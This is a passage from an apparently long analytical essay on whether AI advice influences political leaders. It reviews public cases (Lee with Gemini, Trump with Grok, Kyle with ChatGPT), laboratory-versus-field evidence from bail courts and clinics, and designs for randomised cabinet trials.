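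0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

The government could report that ministers had followed 82% of the AI's recommendations even if the AI had influenced none of their decisions. A list of proposals that ministers changed after reading the AI's assessment, with the reason for each change, would be much better evidence of its influence.

The latest step came on 25 November 2026, when the UAE government presented a platform called FedAI. The National's *UAE unveils FedAI platform to build 'fastest, most efficient government'* (2026) describes it as part of a plan to use AI across government services. The plan concerns the services citizens receive from the state, so it adds little to the evidence on how ministers take advice.

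### President Lee and Gemini

The most detailed recent case comes from South Korea, where the president himself published an AI's answers. On 20 October 2026, the head of a new investigative agency attended a cabinet meeting, and opposition politicians objected that the agency might have to investigate the president or his ministers. The next day, President Lee Jae Myung posted answers from Google's chatbot on X under the heading "I asked Gemini". According to *Why Gemini is at the center of Korean politics* (Yi, 2026), Gemini's answers were that excluding the agency's head contradicted the Government Organization Act, which puts the agency under the president's authority.

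So the president used an AI. The evidence on whether it influenced him is unusually good, because his earlier view was public. He had been calling for such officials to attend since January. *靑 “대통령, AI에 국정 기대는 것 아냐”* (박, 2026), in the newspaper Segye Ilbo, reports his office's statement that the argument was an existing belief he had stated openly in cabinet on 13 October, not something he had discovered through AI. The office had an obvious interest in saying so, but the dates support its account.

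The case also shows a limit of the weight on advice, which is undefined when the advice matches what the person already thought, because there is no distance to move. Gemini may have made the president more confident, or simply given him a convenient way to argue in public, but neither effect would show up in his position.

His opponents then asked the same chatbot their own questions. One member of the main opposition party's leadership asked whether attendance could undermine confidence in the agency's neutrality, and got a warning from Gemini that it could. Another lawmaker told a parliamentary audit that, according to Gemini, regular attendance was inappropriate. A third, Na Kyung-won, accused the president of getting "a biased answer through a biased question".

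These answers don't necessarily conflict, because a president can have the legal power to bring an investigator into cabinet meetings and still damage public trust by doing so. Each side had asked about the point on which its case was stronger. Han also cites the researchers Danaé Metaxa and Alex Engler, who note that chatbots can give different answers to identical questions. A single screenshot is therefore weak evidence of what a model would generally answer, let alone of what the law is. *국정현안 ‘AI답변’ 근거 삼은 李대통령… 적절성 지적* (이, 2026) reports that critics made a similar point when they asked why the president had not cited an official legal review.

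The president's post drew much ridicule, and one opposition politician asked why the country did not replace him with Gemini. But because he had published the answer, anyone could test it, and within two days several people had. If he had read the same answer privately before deciding, nobody outside his office could have pointed out that a different question would have produced a different emphasis. Other leaders may conclude that it is safer not to disclose their use of AI.

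### President Trump and Grok

US President Donald Trump has said very little about his personal use of AI. When reporters on Air Force One asked him about it in September 2026, he said he used it but did not want to tell them how.

TIME magazine published a fuller account on 1 October, quoted in *How Trump Uses AI Chatbots* (Goddard, 2026). The account describes a secret Oval Office meeting in December 2025 between Trump and Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the chatbot Grok. Trump spent hours asking Grok about his presidency and legacy, and also asked how Venezuelans would react if the United States captured their president, Nicolás Maduro. According to an official who was present, Grok answered that Maduro was deeply unpopular and that many Venezuelans would probably celebrate. The following month Trump ordered the mission that captured Maduro, and people celebrated in the streets.

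The headline of Tomazin (2026), *Jaw-Dropping Way Trump, 80, Got Talked Into a War Is Leaked*, goes well beyond the evidence. One unnamed official's account supports the claim that Trump used Grok, but it does not establish that Grok's answer influenced his decision. Trump was already ordering missile strikes on Venezuelan boats, and presumably had advice from people as well. The order of events is equally consistent with Grok persuading Trump and with Trump having already decided and wanting to hear that the decision would be well received.

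Officials did describe an effect on Trump's opinion of Grok, which he came away thinking was "ingenious". If that is accurate, it is a worrying example of learning from one visible outcome. The prediction was easy, since some people will nearly always celebrate the fall of a very unpopular leader. Suppose a good forecaster would have made this prediction 95% of the time and a poor one 90% of the time. Someone who thought Grok equally likely to be either should raise the chance that it is good from 50% to 51%.

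The many reports of this meeting all rely on TIME's account. La Verdad's *Time revela que Trump consultó a la IA Grok* (2026) carries a Spanish news agency's version of the TIME story. Bot Mutiny's *Trump Quizzed Grok on Maduro Capture Reaction, TIME Reports* (2026) retells the story and notes that TIME's article included no response from the White House, Musk or xAI about the exchange. A reader who came across all of these reports could mistake them for independent confirmation.

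The question also shows the danger of leaks. If it was sent to Grok through the ordinary commercial service, a company's servers held a sign of the president's intentions a month before the raid. There is no public evidence that anyone exploited this.

### Sweden, Britain and Ireland

European cases involve less dramatic questions. Il Blog di Beppe Grillo (2025), in *Quando il politico consulta ChatGPT*, recounts that the Swedish prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, admitted to the business newspaper Dagens Industri in 2025 that he used AI tools for a second opinion. His spokesperson said that no security-sensitive information went into them. Kristersson gave no example of a decision in which the second opinion had prevailed over the first. If the spokesperson was right, the tools also lacked the secret facts on the matters where a mistake would be most serious.

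The closest thing to a published log of a leader's AI use comes from Britain. In March 2025 New Scientist obtained ChatGPT prompts from Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, through a freedom of information request. Kyle had asked why small businesses were slow to adopt AI, which podcasts would help him reach a wide audience, and what terms such as "antimatter" and "digital inclusion" meant. His department said the tool did not replace the advice he received from officials.

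The questions and answers are both public, so there is no doubt that Kyle used AI. Its influence on him would be easiest to investigate for the podcasts, by comparing the suggestions with the programmes he later appeared on. Even a match would prove little, since a press officer might have suggested the same ones. The influence of the answer about businesses and AI would be harder to isolate, because a technology secretary reads so much else on the subject. Freedom of information laws also usually exempt national security, so requests under them will reveal less about the use of AI in decisions about war than about routine uses such as choosing podcasts.

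The public learned that a Downing Street aide had used ChatGPT for Andy Burnham's speech because a train passenger photographed the aide's screen. The aide was asking how to make the speech more "emotive", according to New Vision's *UK govt says PM's speeches are mostly all his own work* (2026). Downing Street replied that Burnham writes most of his own speeches. The incident is evidence that a member of his staff used AI, not that Burnham did, and it concerned only the tone of a speech. None of the suggestions reportedly survived, but this can't be checked against the draft because only the speech is public.

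Hosford reported in August 2026 that Irish departments denied using AI to answer parliament or the media. The denial suggests that the departments have access to some AI tools and a rule against this use. A department can be confident of what its rule is, but it can vouch that staff follow it only if it checks. Its records would not show an official breaking the rule on a personal phone.

### How far each case goes

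None of these cases supports the claim that a leader decided better because of AI. The other three claims fare differently.

| Case | Access | Use | Influence on a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE, National AI System | Announced for January 2026 | Likely, no figures | No public evidence |
| UAE, Cabinet AI Advisor | Approved September 2026 | Likely, no figures | No public evidence |
| Lee and Gemini | Yes | Yes, he published it | Unlikely, since his view came first |
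| Trump and Grok | Yes | Yes, according to one unnamed official | Possible but not shown |
| Kristersson | Yes | Yes, by his own account | Possible but not shown |
| Kyle and ChatGPT | Yes | Yes, the prompts are public | Possible but not shown |
| Burnham's aide | Yes, for the aide | Yes, by the aide | Reportedly none, and only a speech |
| Irish departments | Some tools | Denied for answers to parliament and press | No public evidence |

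The last column does not rule out AI influence on leaders, because the ways cases become public tend to hide it. A leader is most likely to publish an AI's answer when it supports a position the leader has already taken, as Lee did, and such an answer is least likely to change the decision. A leader who is still undecided and asks in private is most open to influence, but if the answer settles the matter, the public will probably hear only the leader's own reasons.

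## Where laboratory and field results can be compared

The public record of leaders' use of AI is too thin to compare with the experiments. But in other fields, researchers have studied the same behaviour in experiments and in real life, which gives some idea of what changes when decisions have consequences. The Israeli targeting experiments and the reports from Gaza match only loosely, because the experiments measured trust and the reports described haste. Other pairs match more closely, including two in which an algorithm advised people who had the authority to decide.

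### Psychology in general

The broadest comparison is *Revisiting Truth or Triviality* (Mitchell, 2012), which used 217 pairs of laboratory and field results from 82 meta-analyses. Laboratory and field effects had a correlation of about 0.71, so effects that were large in the laboratory also tended to be large outside it. But 14% of the laboratory effects changed direction in the field.

Effects can change sign between the laboratory and the field even when the two sets of results are highly correlated, because correlation only measures whether they rise and fall together. If every field effect were 0.1 lower than its laboratory counterpart, the correlation would be a perfect 1, yet every positive laboratory effect below 0.1 would have reversed. In Mitchell's data the average effect was 0.17 in both settings, but the differences within pairs had a standard deviation of 0.18, so a single laboratory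 result predicted the size of its field counterpart poorly.

Small effects reversed direction between the laboratory and the field 23% of the time, compared with 6% for medium effects and 3% for large ones. In *Do psychology findings replicate outside the lab?* (Jarrett, 2012), Mitchell warns that a surprising number of laboratory findings may be "affirmatively misleading" about the world outside.

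Two findings about AI advice can be converted approximately to correlations with the formula r = d/√(d² + 4). The gain from giving a person an AI, 0.64 standard deviations in the 2024 meta-analysis, becomes about 0.30, a medium effect by the usual rule of thumb. The average aversion to AI, 0.21 standard deviations, becomes about 0.10, a small effect. Judging by Mitchell's comparison of laboratory and field results, the gain would probably keep its direction in government, while the aversion could more easily turn into a preference, as it already has in some newer experiments.

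The agreement between laboratory and field results also varied by subject. According to *How do occupational psychology lab experiments hold up in the real world?* (Fradera, 2012), the correlation was 0.89 in occupational psychology, where only two of 71 effects reversed, and 0.53 in social psychology, where reversals were nearly ten times as likely. Taking advice at work could belong to either field. A minister weighing a forecast is doing a job, but may also worry about looking foolish in front of colleagues, which is the kind of situation social psychologists study.

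### Corrupt candidates

Voters seem to punish corruption much more in survey experiments than in real elections. *Corruption Information and Vote Share* (Incerti, 2020) combined experiments in which people were told about a politician's corrupt acts. Corrupt candidates lost about 32 percentage points of vote share in survey experiments, but about zero in field experiments, where researchers inform real voters before an election. *Voter information campaigns and political accountability* (Dunning, Grossman and colleagues, 2019), a meta-analysis of six coordinated field experiments, also found no overall evidence that such campaigns change how people vote.

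Incerti thinks both methods contribute to the gap between survey and field results. Survey respondents may want to give the respectable answer, and they can reject a corrupt candidate on a questionnaire without giving anything up, whereas a real voter might have to abandon a preferred party. In the field, many voters never read the leaflet or already know what it says.

Unread leaflets probably cannot explain the whole gap between the survey and field results. If learning about the corruption lowered a candidate's support by 32 points and only one voter in ten read the leaflet, the field experiment should still find a loss of about 3 points. The loss would shrink to zero only if almost nobody read it. Some of the 32 points therefore probably came from the survey itself, though Incerti warns that the field estimates may also miss the true effect.

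The experiments on blaming doctors and judges over AI advice asked people to react to a described decision, and their answers had no consequences for them. If a poll found that a third of voters would abandon a minister who followed an AI, far fewer might do so at an election, because they would also be choosing a government. The minister might still act on the poll, so an effect that exists only in surveys could change a real decision.

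### Nudges in journals and in government

A result can also shrink in the field because the original estimate was too high. In *RCTs to Scale*, DellaVigna and Linos (2022) compared 126 trials of "nudges", small changes in how a choice is presented, such as rewording a reminder letter, with trials published in academic journals. The 126 trials covered 23 million people and included every trial run by two of the largest government nudge units in the United States. The average nudge raised take-up by 8.7 percentage points in the journal trials and by 1.4 points in the government trials.

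The average effect of nudges is 7.3 points lower in government trials than in published academic studies, a drop of five sixths. DellaVigna and Linos estimate that selective publication, made worse by small samples, explains about 70% of this gap. Differences between the nudges themselves explain most of the rest. About 5 of the 7.3 points therefore probably don't reflect a real loss of effect when governments use nudges.

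Selective publication can inflate an average even if every researcher is honest. Suppose a nudge truly raises take-up by 2 percentage points, and many small trials each estimate its effect with a standard error of 4 points. An estimate has to exceed about 7.8 points to be statistically significant, which happens in about 7% of trials. If journals publish only those trials, the published average will be about 9.6 points, nearly five times the true effect. If a large government trial then finds an effect of 2 points, the drop from the published average does not show that the nudge works less well in the field.

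Small experiments on advice-taking can have the same problem, especially when the result is striking. The larger of the two estimates of how power affects advice-taking is an example. Findings from large or repeated experiments are a safer starting point. A researcher who later finds a smaller effect among officials should check the original estimate before concluding that the officials have better judgement.

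### Risk scores online and in court

Pretrial release is the closest match among public decisions. Shortly after an arrest, an American judge decides whether the person can go home until trial. In many courts, an algorithm scores the risk of letting them go. The judge has to weigh public safety against the harm of jailing somebody who has not been convicted.

In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) asked people recruited online to read short profiles of real defendants and predict how likely each was to miss court or be arrested again. Participants who saw an algorithm's score predicted better than those who did not, but worse than the algorithm alone. They were also poor at judging how accurate the algorithm was, and its scores raised their estimates more for Black defendants than for white ones. Apart from the racial difference, these results are typical of laboratory studies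 of AI advice.

In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), Imai, Jiang and colleagues describe what they believe is the first randomised trial of risk scores in a working court, in Dane County, Wisconsin. A clerk numbered cases as they arrived, and court staff gave the judge a printout from the Public Safety Assessment only when the number was even. The printout rated the defendant's risk of missing court and of committing a new crime, each from 1 to 6, flagged a risk of violence, and recommended either cash bail or a signature bond, which is release on a written promise to return. The algorithm used age and criminal history, but not race or gender.

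The first year produced 1,891 usable cases. The judge granted a signature bond in 705 of the 943 cases without scores (74.8%) and 705 of the 948 cases with them (74.4%). Anyone looking only at these totals would conclude that the judge ignored the algorithm.

A later analysis, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025), compared each decision with the algorithm's recommendation, including in cases where the judge never saw the recommendation.

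| | Judge without the printout | Judge with the printout |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and algorithm agree | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Algorithm recommends cash bail, judge gives a signature bond | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Algorithm recommends a signature bond, judge sets cash bail | 9.4% | 7.4% |

Agreement rose by 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0. The judge became stricter with some people and more lenient with others, so the scores changed who had to pay bail but had little effect on how many did.

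These figures allow a rough comparison with the weight on advice. Without the printout, the judge and the algorithm disagreed in 30.1% of cases. The printout reduced that by 5.6 percentage points, or about 19%. The margin of error runs from roughly 6% to 32%, which is below the 40% that people typically move toward the advice in experiments. The measures differ because a judge who becomes slightly more worried about someone will often still make the same yes-or-no decision, so the judge's opinions could have moved further than the decisions did.

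### Did the decisions improve?

It is harder to establish whether the scores made the judge more accurate, because nobody can observe how a person given cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond. Anyone evaluating a minister's decision has the same difficulty.

Random assignment gives researchers a way round this. The proportion of people who would commit a new crime if released on a signature should be about the same in both groups. The change in the judge's error rate is therefore:

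(change in the share released on a signature who offend) − (change in the share released on a signature who do not)

In Imai and colleagues' data, the share of people who were mistakenly released and went on to offend fell from 22.4% without the printout to 21.3% with it. The share who were released and stayed out of trouble rose from 52.4% to 53.1%, so unnecessary bail fell by 0.7 points. Together, these errors fell by just under 2 points, but the margin of error on this simple estimate is about 7 points either way. The fuller analysis by Ben-Michael and colleagues also found no significant improvement.

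The algorithm did not outperform the judge, though it had outperformed Green and Chen's participants. Following its recommendation in every case would have led to more unnecessary bail. Given the same facts, Llama 3, an open model from 2024, was also harsher than the judge and made more errors. For missed court dates, the judge was clearly preferable to the algorithm if an unnecessary bail was at least 1.63 times as bad as a mistaken release. At the lower ratios tested, the comparison was inconclusive.

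Differences in information probably explain much of the reversal. Online participants read a short profile that contained little the algorithm didn't have. The judge had a police officer's sworn account of the incident, and sometimes heard about the person's job and family. Ministers, too, often have information that an AI lacks. Experiments that give the person and the machine the same facts may therefore exaggerate how often a government would do better to follow the machine's advice.

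The trial also weakens a hopeful laboratory result. In the 2024 meta-analysis, people who were better than the AI improved further when they could consult it, apparently because they knew when to overrule it. The judge in Dane County also made better decisions than the algorithm, but its advice did not detectably improve them. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the judge did not necessarily override the algorithm in the right cases. The potential gain was also small, since even their best rule for when to show the printout would have lowered the error rate by only about 1 percentage point.

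Green and Chen's racial finding did not clearly carry over either. Imai and colleagues found no substantial effect on racial differences in the judge's decisions, but they did find hints of a wider gap between the sexes. Cash bail fell from 21% to 16% of cases among women and rose from 26% to 28% among men, though changes of that size could be due to chance.

These results come from one court and about 40% of the trial's cases. The same judge decided cases with and without the printout, and might have learned the algorithm's patterns and applied them to the odd-numbered cases, which had no printout. That would make the algorithm's influence look smaller than it was. The researchers kept only each person's first arrest to limit such problems.

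Evidence from a different kind of court decision supports the same conclusion. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2022), Stevenson and Doleac tracked how sentences changed after Virginia introduced risk scores, without randomising cases. Judges often overrode the recommendations, but the scores still tended to lengthen sentences for people with high scores and shorten them for people with low scores. The study found no robust evidence that reoffending fell.

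Many of the overrides concerned young defendants. Youth raises the predicted risk of reoffending, but judges have long treated it as a reason for mercy. A judge who spares a 19-year-old with a high score may fully believe the score but be pursuing an aim the algorithm does not measure, even though the decision would look like algorithm aversion in the record.

### AI in written cases and working clinics

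Pretrial scores come from simple formulas that cannot answer a judge's questions. Clinical trials have tested language models, but mostly ones from before 2026.

AI models appear to diagnose written cases very well. Goh and colleagues (2024) gave 50 American doctors written cases to diagnose. Doctors who could use GPT-4 scored 76% and those with only their usual reference sources scored 74%, which was not a significant difference. GPT-4 alone scored about 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. If those results carried over to a clinic, an AI would catch many mistakes, but only if clinicians acted on its advice.

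*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) reports a study that was closer to real care than written cases are. At two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, 21 community health workers examined patients and wrote a care plan for each. They then read feedback from a language model and could revise the plan. Patients next saw a doctor, who treated them without using the health worker's plan, so mistakes in the plan could not harm them.

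The AI made 3.75 recommendations per patient on average, and the health workers followed about a third of them, close to the share expected from advice experiments. They changed the prescriptions in 54% of their plans. But they were only slightly better than chance at picking the recommendations that brought their plans closer to the doctor's, so they filtered out very little bad advice. Experiments have found much the same weakness in people choosing between right and wrong AI answers.

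Whether the AI appeared to help depended on who judged the plans. Academic doctors who read the notes afterwards, without knowing which had AI help, preferred the assisted versions, but doctors who had examined the same patients saw little or no improvement. Laboratory tests showed that the AI led health workers to drop some unnecessary malaria tests but add unnecessary tests for anaemia and urinary infections. It did not lead them to find significantly more of the patients who were ill.

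The largest studies come from Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree. As an officer fills in the patient's record, a system called AI Consult reviews it in the background and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Officers must acknowledge a red alert before continuing, but they still make the decision.

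*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 patient visits to clinical officers with and without AI Consult, which then ran on GPT-4o. Penda and OpenAI staff carried out most of the work. Independent doctors who reviewed the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, but the difference was not significant.

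The study also reports that AI use prevented one diagnostic error per 18.1 visits, which lowers the error rate by 5.5 percentage points. If that was a 16% relative reduction, reviewers must have found diagnostic errors in about 35% of visits without AI. The same calculation gives about 55% for treatment errors. Yet only about 4% of patients said they were not feeling better. Most errors that a reviewer can find in a note evidently do not stop a patient from recovering, so a large reduction in these errors can produce a small improvement in health.

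A randomised trial at 16 Penda clinics has since tested this directly. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the AI, and followed 9,691 patients in 2025. The main outcome, treatment failure within 14 days as judged by experts, occurred in 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group.

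Unlike the raw percentages, the adjusted result leans towards the AI, with an odds ratio of 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic contributed 1,088 patients with AI and 401 without, and another 90 with and 585 without. The raw percentages therefore partly reflect differences between clinics, which the adjustment accounts for, along with differences between officers. The adjusted result corresponds to about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients with AI, but is also compatible with no benefit.

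Treatment failure was so rare that the trial could easily have missed a modest but useful benefit, though its result is good evidence against a dramatic one. With about 4,700 patients in each group and a failure rate of 2%, the AI would have had to prevent more than a third of failures for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. Differences between officers would raise that threshold.

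Reviewers again preferred the notes written with AI, and the odds that they considered the diagnosis appropriate were 1.74 times as high for those notes. NIHR Birmingham BRC reported the finding under the headline *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026). But Agweyu and colleagues found no clear improvement in specific decisions, such as whether patients with a fever received antibiotics correctly.

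Officers also left much of the AI's advice unused. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Officers followed 20% completely and 57% partly, and ignored 23%. The panel considered the officers' response unjustified 72% of the time. Since nearly all the alerts were sound, the main problem was probably that officers underused good advice, which is closer to algorithm aversion than to automation bias. They may have had practical reasons, though. Penda's staff found in earlier testing that it was awkward for officers to change a plan after telling the patient about it. A minister might find it even harder to change a decision after briefing the press.

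The difference between the results for notes and the results for patients may be the most useful finding for governments. A permanent secretary who compares submissions written with and without AI is like the academic doctors in Kano, who could judge only what was written. AI is good at producing complete, well-argued submissions, but the clinical evidence suggests that better submissions may not lead to better policies.

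### How close a court or a clinic is to a cabinet

Judges and clinicians have a legal duty to decide, must fit each decision into a busy day, and can harm other people if they are wrong. In real cases, they still shifted their decisions part of the way towards AI advice, and they still misjudged which advice to take. This counters one objection to the laboratory evidence, that people follow AI advice only because nothing is at stake.

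Other features of a cabinet are missing.

| | Judge in Dane County | Clinical officer at Penda | Minister |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of similar decisions | 1,891 in the first year of the trial | About 90 trial patients each in 12 weeks | Few, and often unlike each other |
| How the AI's advice arrives | A printout | An alert on the screen | Usually through officials |
| Time before researchers can score the result | Up to a year | 14 days | Often years, if ever |
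| Whose agreement is needed | Nobody's | The patient's | Colleagues', and often parliament's |

These trials were possible because the same kind of decision was made many times. Suppose a cabinet took 50 major decisions a year, received AI advice on a random half of them, and agreed on how to score each one as a success or a failure. After a year, the margin of error on the difference in success rates would be about 28 percentage points either way. The cabinet would need almost 38 years to reach the number of cases that Dane County supplied in one year, and even that number left a margin of 7 points. Few governments last 38 years, and any AI system would change in that time.

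Making the same kind of decision repeatedly also gives the decision-maker experience. A judge who has handled hundreds of bail cases has a settled sense of who will return to court, so a risk score is less likely to change the judge's mind. Ministers facing their first bank failure lack that experience and might give an AI's forecast more weight. Opponents, party commitments and advisers also affect how ministers use a forecast, and studies of bail hearings do not test those influences. Trials that gave research evidence to mayors come closer to those conditions, though the advice did not come from an AI.

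## Studies that could test AI advice in a cabinet

Researchers have already run randomised trials on the real decisions of elected politicians and their staff. The trials described here did not involve AI, but they show what governments will allow and how large an effect is realistic.

### Mayors and city officials

Brazilian mayors are a reasonable stand-in for heads of government, because voters elect them directly and they have wide powers over local policy. At a 2016 convention for incoming mayors, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (*How Research Affects Policy*, 2021) invited 881 of 1,818 mayors, chosen at random, to a 45-minute session about research on reminder letters to taxpayers. Of those invited, 37.9% came. Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers who did not know which mayors had been invited phoned each municipality to ask whether it sent reminders.

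In the comparison group, 31.7% of respondents said that it did. Attending the session raised that share by an estimated 10.3 percentage points, with a standard error of 5.3, so the true effect could be from about zero to 21 points. The average effect across everyone invited, including those who stayed away, was about 4 points. Mayors might also respond less to research on a costly or divisive policy than to research on reminder letters, which are cheap and uncontroversial.

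In a separate experiment, 764 municipal officials, most of them mayors, estimated how much an early childhood programme would improve test scores, saw the result of a real study, and estimated again. They shifted their estimates roughly a third of the way towards the study's result, which is close to the weight that laboratory participants give to AI advice. About a quarter did not change their estimates at all. This is unusually direct evidence that elected leaders weigh outside information much as other people do, although the second estimate came only minutes after the first and did not commit anyone to a policy.

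Officials may still misread the information. Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, surveyed 400 people, mainly through two international development banks. About a fifth were policymakers, such as programme officers and mid-level ministry staff, and the rest were aid agency staff and researchers. Each person assigned probabilities to the possible effects of a programme, saw invented results that were better or worse than they expected, and then assigned probabilities again.

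Respondents changed their beliefs more after good news than after bad news, and they paid too little attention to confidence intervals. Vivalt and Coville calculate that these biases could lead people to expect an effect almost 10% larger than they should, within a range 31% too narrow. Hjort and colleagues found no preference for good news among the officials they studied, so that bias may depend on the people or the task. Vivalt and Coville's respondents paid more attention to precision when they saw a sample size instead of a confidence interval. An AI forecast might therefore be clearer to a minister if it came with the number of earlier programmes it was based on.

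Changing a policymaker's mind does not necessarily change the policy. In *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2023) followed up 73 trials in which 30 American cities had tested small changes to letters, emails and other messages. The cities adopted the tested change in 27% of cases. The strength of the evidence made little difference. Cities adopted 30% of the changes with a statistically significant benefit and 25% of those that had appeared to do harm.

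The best predictor of adoption was whether the city was already sending the message before the trial. Cities adopted 67% of changes to existing messages (14 of 21) but 12% of changes that required a new message (6 of 52). Researchers and specialists had predicted a gap of 11 percentage points, and the actual gap was 55. The trials did not randomise whether a message was new, but the gap remained when DellaVigna and colleagues compared trials within the same city. They attribute it mainly to organisational inertia.

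A cabinet trial should put AI advice into papers that ministers already receive. If ministers had to log in to a new system, the trial might show no effect just because nobody logged in.

### Legislators and randomly chosen briefings

The closest precedent for a cabinet trial took place in an American state legislature. *Legislating while Learning* (Zelizer 2018) reports an experiment in which a staff member of the legislature's veterans caucus briefed 76 legislators in one-to-one meetings. The staff member briefed each legislator on four bills, chosen at random from 16 about military veterans. A printed report set out the current law, the problem, the proposed solution and the cost, much as a submission to a minister would.

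All 76 legislators agreed to a meeting. They cosponsored 13.5% of the bills on which they were assigned a briefing and 8.1% of the others. One bill had drafting flaws, and legislators who heard about them were less likely to support it. Information had the most influence on bills that legislators were already inclined to favour, which is a form of selective adherence.

Zelizer found no sign that a briefing on one bill affected positions on another, but legislators did influence each other. *When one state legislator changes their position expect others to follow* (Zelizer, 2019) describes legislatures as groups of interdependent decision-makers. Ministers are probably interdependent too. If a briefing raises the recipient's support by 10 points and a colleague's by 4, comparing the two will show an effect of only 6 points.

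### Adding an AI annex at random

Zelizer's method could be adapted to the papers on which ministers decide:

1. The government and the researchers agree which submissions qualify. They leave out secret and urgent matters.
2. Officials finish the submission. An AI then writes a one-page annex with a recommendation, its reasons and a forecast.
3. A computer decides at random whether the minister receives the annex. If not, the system stores it unread.
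4. The private office records what the minister decided and whether the minister opened the annex.

The order prevents officials from changing a particular draft because they know an annex will accompany it. Ideally, the people affected by a decision would not know about the annex either. Ben-Michael and colleagues explicitly assume this in their analysis of the judge trial, because a person who knows that an AI was involved might behave differently.

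As they did for the judge, researchers would then measure the annex's influence by comparing how often ministers agreed with the AI when they had the annex and when they did not.

The main risk is that ministers apply lessons from the annexes to submissions that arrive without one, as the judge might have done. In Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, only 51 of the 274 reviewed trials of algorithmic advice dealt with changes in behaviour over time. Wang and Baiocchi separate four effects, which an invented example can illustrate. Suppose that a year into a trial, the share of good decisions depends on a minister's experience as follows:

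| Minister's experience | Good decisions |
|---|---|
| Has never had an annex | 50% |
| Receives one now for the first time | 54% |
| Has always had one, including now | 60% |
| Has always had one until now | 55% |

The global effect, which compares always having the annex with never having it, is 10 points. It is the sum of an immediate effect of 4 points and a habituation effect, the extra benefit of being used to the advice, of 6 points. Ministers who have used the annexes also decide better without one, and this skilling effect is 5 points.

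If ministers learned just as much from seeing annexes on half of submissions, the trial would compare 60% with 55% and measure an effect of 5 points, half of the global effect. If ministers had instead grown dependent on the AI and made 45% of decisions well without it, the trial would measure an effect of 15 points and overstate the benefit.

### What 600 submissions could show

Suppose 20 ministries each put 30 qualifying submissions to their minister in a year, giving 600 decisions. Without the annex, ministers would choose the AI's preferred option about half the time. The researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the usual 5% significance level.

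If each submission has its own random draw and the decisions are independent, the standard error of the difference is:

√(0.25/300 + 0.25/300) ≈ 0.041

The smallest effect the trial could reliably detect is 2.8 times that, or about 11 percentage points.

To stop lessons from carrying over between submissions, researchers could give the annex to ten whole ministries and withhold it from the other ten. But decisions within a ministry tend to resemble each other, since they share a minister, a budget and a set of officials. The intra-ministry correlation measures this resemblance. At 0.1, a tenth of the variation in decisions lies between ministries, and the number of independent decisions to which the 600 are equivalent is:

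600 / (1 + (30 − 1) × 0.1) = 600 / 3.9 ≈ 154

The standard error doubles to about 0.081, and the smallest detectable effect rises to about 23 points. Both figures are sensitive to the assumed correlation of 0.1.

| Intra-ministry correlation | Equivalent independent decisions | Detectable effect (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 600 | 11 |
| 0.05 | 245 | 18 |
| 0.1 | 154 | 23 |
| 0.2 | 88 | 30 |

Collecting more submissions from the same ministries would hardly help. With a correlation of 0.1, the detectable effect would still be about 20 points even if each ministry supplied an unlimited number. Adding ministries would help much more. If five governments ran the same trial together, they would have 100 ministries and could detect an effect of about 10 points.

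Few plausible effects are as large as 23 points. The printout in Dane County raised the judge's agreement with the algorithm by 5.6 points. On the assumptions above, the trial would need about 2,500 separately randomized submissions to detect an effect that size, which would take just over four years. Zelizer could detect an effect of 5.4 points with 1,216 pairs of legislators and bills partly because cosponsorship was rare, and rare outcomes vary less by chance.

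The trial would be weakened further if ministers left some annexes unread or asked to see those withheld. If they opened 70% of the annexes they received and asked to see 20% of those withheld, the share of submissions read with AI advice would differ between the two groups by only 50 percentage points. The measured effect would halve, and the trial would need four times as many submissions to detect it. Researchers would still have to compare the groups as originally assigned, because ministers who seek out AI advice may differ from those who ignore it.

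Drawing lots for each submission makes a trial more precise but may introduce a bias that drawing lots for whole ministries avoids. A trial of whole ministries, however, could detect only a very large effect. A sensible compromise would be to draw lots for each submission in most ministries and leave a few ministries without any annexes. Comparing the two groups could give a rough indication of whether the ministries that receive annexes had changed how they decide without AI.

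### Staggering access across ministries

Governments often introduce new software in stages, so they could draw lots for the order in which ministries receive an AI. Researchers would then compare ministries that have it with those still waiting, so they don't mistake the effects of an election or budget crisis for effects of the AI.

Wang and Baiocchi recommend also taking the tool away from some users on different dates. In this "double wedge" design, some users always have the tool, some never do, some gain it and some lose it. The design can estimate all four effects, including whether people decide worse after losing the AI.

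This design needs many decision-makers. With five periods there are ten possible schedules. If 20 ministries were divided evenly, two would follow each schedule, and the global effect in the final period would be estimated by comparing two ministries with two others. A scandal in one of them could outweigh any effect of the AI. Wang and Baiocchi also assume that the algorithm does not change, although suppliers update models often, and that one user's access does not affect another user's decisions, although ministers talk to each other.

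A version that introduced AI advice at staggered times and never withdrew it would be easier to run, but it could not measure the effect on users' own skills. It would be most useful if several governments took part.

### Advice that nobody sees until later

A government unwilling to let an AI influence ministers could still find out what the AI would have advised. The AI would receive each submission when the minister did, and a time-stamped system would lock its answer away until an agreed date. Researchers would then compare the answer with the minister's decision and the outcome.

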